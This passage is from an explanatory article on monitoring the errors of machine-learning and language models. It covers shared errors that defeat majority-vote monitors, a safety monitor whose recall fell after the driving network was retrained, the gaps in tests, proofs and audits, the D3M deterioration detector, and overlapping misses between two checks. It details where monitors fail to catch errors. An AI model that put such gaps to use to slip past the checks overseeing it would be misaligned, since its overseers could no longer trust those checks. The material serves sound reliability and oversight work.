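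Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively know the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared errors also came from faulty questions. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

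Errors that all the models share matter most for monitoring, because comparing the models' answers cannot reveal them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors on 200 radiology questions with four groups of three models. When the models answered from memory, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, and the majority vote was wrong on 17.0%. When they also received passages from a radiology reference site, the figures were 6.5% and 14.5%. A monitor that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore have caught about 65% of the vote's errors without the passages and about 55% with them. The shared passages could have led the models to the same mistakes, but 200 questions are too few to establish this.

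### Where voting helps

Voting works well when errors are random. A majority vote removed almost all the arithmetic slips in the MD5 experiment described earlier. Averaging five image networks narrowed the gap between their confidence scores and an ideal monitor.

A vote can also protect a developer who doesn't know which model is best. On the Colombian questions, the vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model. To beat the vote, the developer would have had to identify Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best model, which requires labelled questions. The groups in the clinical study also beat the average of all 34 models tested, but some of those groups were made up of strong models. On average, a group's vote was less accurate than its best member.

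Asking one model repeatedly helps less, because all the answers come from the same weights. Wind and colleagues had eight models answer each question several times, usually 20, and took the most common answer. Without outside evidence, average accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 80.0%. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones and found larger gains when the two models differed more. A developer choosing a second model should therefore measure how often it errs on questions the first model gets wrong, as well as its overall accuracy.

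### When better training weakens the monitor

Even a monitor with its own sensor and no machine learning can become less effective when the model it monitors changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network drove the car, and a separate program detected obstacles and braked, using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers tested the network at five stages of its training, with 2,400 trips at each stage. They recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

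The table compares the second and fifth stages. Terrosi and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the monitor's recall, which here is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km, no monitor | Monitor recall | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
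| | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Further training made the network itself safer, but the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the car with the monitor crashed 0.154 times per kilometre at the second stage and 0.174 times at the fifth. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's recall had stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 at the fifth stage, which is 39% too low.

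The car was far from roadworthy, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have proved that the effect can occur. They do not say how common it is. Still, an unchanged monitor may catch a different share of a model's errors after retraining, so the developer has to measure its recall again.

### Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

Some checks compare the output with a fact about the world or a formal rule. These checks avoid errors that language models share, but each has its own gaps.

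| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | tests with known right results | inputs outside the tests, and misunderstandings common to code and tests |
| Checking a proof with a program | a formal version of the claim and of every step | differences between the formal claim and the intended one |
| Consulting a source | a relevant and correct document | mistakes in the document or in how the model reads it |
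| A different sensor | a separate measurement of the same scene | conditions that mislead both sensors |
| Waiting for the outcome | a reliable record of what happened | harm before the outcome is known, and outcomes that nobody observes |
| Auditing accepted outputs | a random sample and someone who can find the right answers | most individual errors, and very rare kinds of error |

A program can pass its tests and still have a rare fault. One that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests, the number Knight and Leveson required. If the same language model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. For example, a valid proof about positive whole numbers may not settle a question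 about all whole numbers.

In the clinical study, the benefit of a source depended heavily on its quality. Explanations written by clinicians raised the average accuracy of the 34 models from 73.5% to 94.1%, but the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote them. Ordinary retrieval raised it only to 76.0%. Physical backups can also share a weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

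Later outcomes can reveal errors that people and models both overlook, but they may arrive too late to prevent harm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so it can take two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's prediction can never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

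### Audits of accepted outputs

An audit measures the errors that get past every other check. The developer draws a random sample of accepted outputs and has people establish the right answers, preferably without seeing the model's answer first. Random selection matters because users report only the errors they notice, and a confident error often looks right.

If auditors check 1,000 accepted outputs and find five errors, the estimated error rate among accepted outputs is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16% to 1.2%. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The audit corrects only the errors in the sample, so it is mainly useful for judging whether the system is good enough to stay in service.

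A second language model could audit many more outputs, but it would miss the errors it shares with the first. If it shared three of the five errors above, the measured error rate would be 0.2% instead of 0.5%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, they found a similar distortion, which made less accurate models look better than they were and more accurate ones look worse. They recommend calibrating such estimates against verified answers for each pair of models. People can do this by checking a random sample of the outputs the second model has checked, including those it accepted.

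### Why deterioration monitors miss original errors

Many developers also monitor a model for signs that it is getting worse. Nguyen and colleagues define deterioration as

err(f; Q) > err(f; P)

where err is the error rate of the model f, P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution of inputs in use. A model that was wrong on 5% of inputs before release and is still wrong on 5% has not deteriorated, so even a perfect detector of deterioration would stay silent.

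Their method, D3M, does not need labels during use. Before release, it draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measures how often each disagrees with the model on batches of held-out inputs. It records the highest disagreement rate for each batch. In use, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest rate exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded rates. Because this baseline already includes the model's original errors, about 10% of batches from the training distribution will exceed the limit by chance, whether the model is wrong on 0.1% of inputs or on 20%.

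D3M can still help with some in-distribution errors in the broad sense used here. If inputs that were extremely rare in training become common in use, the error rate may rise and the versions may start to disagree. But the versions share every layer except the last, so they may make the same mistakes without disagreeing, and D3M would then miss the change. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that varying only the last layer makes the versions less diverse.

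### The remaining error rate after two checks

In an invented example, a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 labelled test cases. A confidence threshold catches 140 of the errors and misses 60. Comparison with a second model catches 120 and misses 80. The system withholds any output that either check flags, including 800 correct answers.

If the two checks miss errors independently, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still accepted is

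2% × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.24%

or 24 errors in 10,000 cases. Without the assumption of independence, the recall figures only set limits. At best, each check catches everything that the other misses, and no error remains. At worst, the second model agrees with all 60 errors that the threshold misses, and the comparison adds nothing.

To find the actual number, the developer counts the test errors that pass both checks. If there are 42, the second model misses 70% of the errors that got past the confidence threshold, although it misses only 40% of errors overall.

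| Assumption about the two checks | Errors accepted | Share of all outputs | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They miss entirely different errors | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| They miss errors independently | 24 | 0.24% | 0.27% |
| Overlap counted in the test | 42 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| The overlap is as large as possible | 60 | 0.60% | 0.66% |

The independent estimate of 24 is too low by almost half. The count of 42 has a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 57, which is entirely above 24.

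Counting the errors that pass both checks becomes impractical when they are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. If each check missed one error in 1,000 and the misses were independent, one error in a million would get past both, and a developer would need millions of known errors to test that prediction.

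At the rates in the example, an audit after release can test the estimate. A random sample of 1,000 accepted outputs should contain about five errors, too few to distinguish 0.27% from 0.66%. A sample of 5,000 should contain about 23, which would give an interval from 0.29% to 0.69%, just enough to rule out the 0.27% estimate based on independence.
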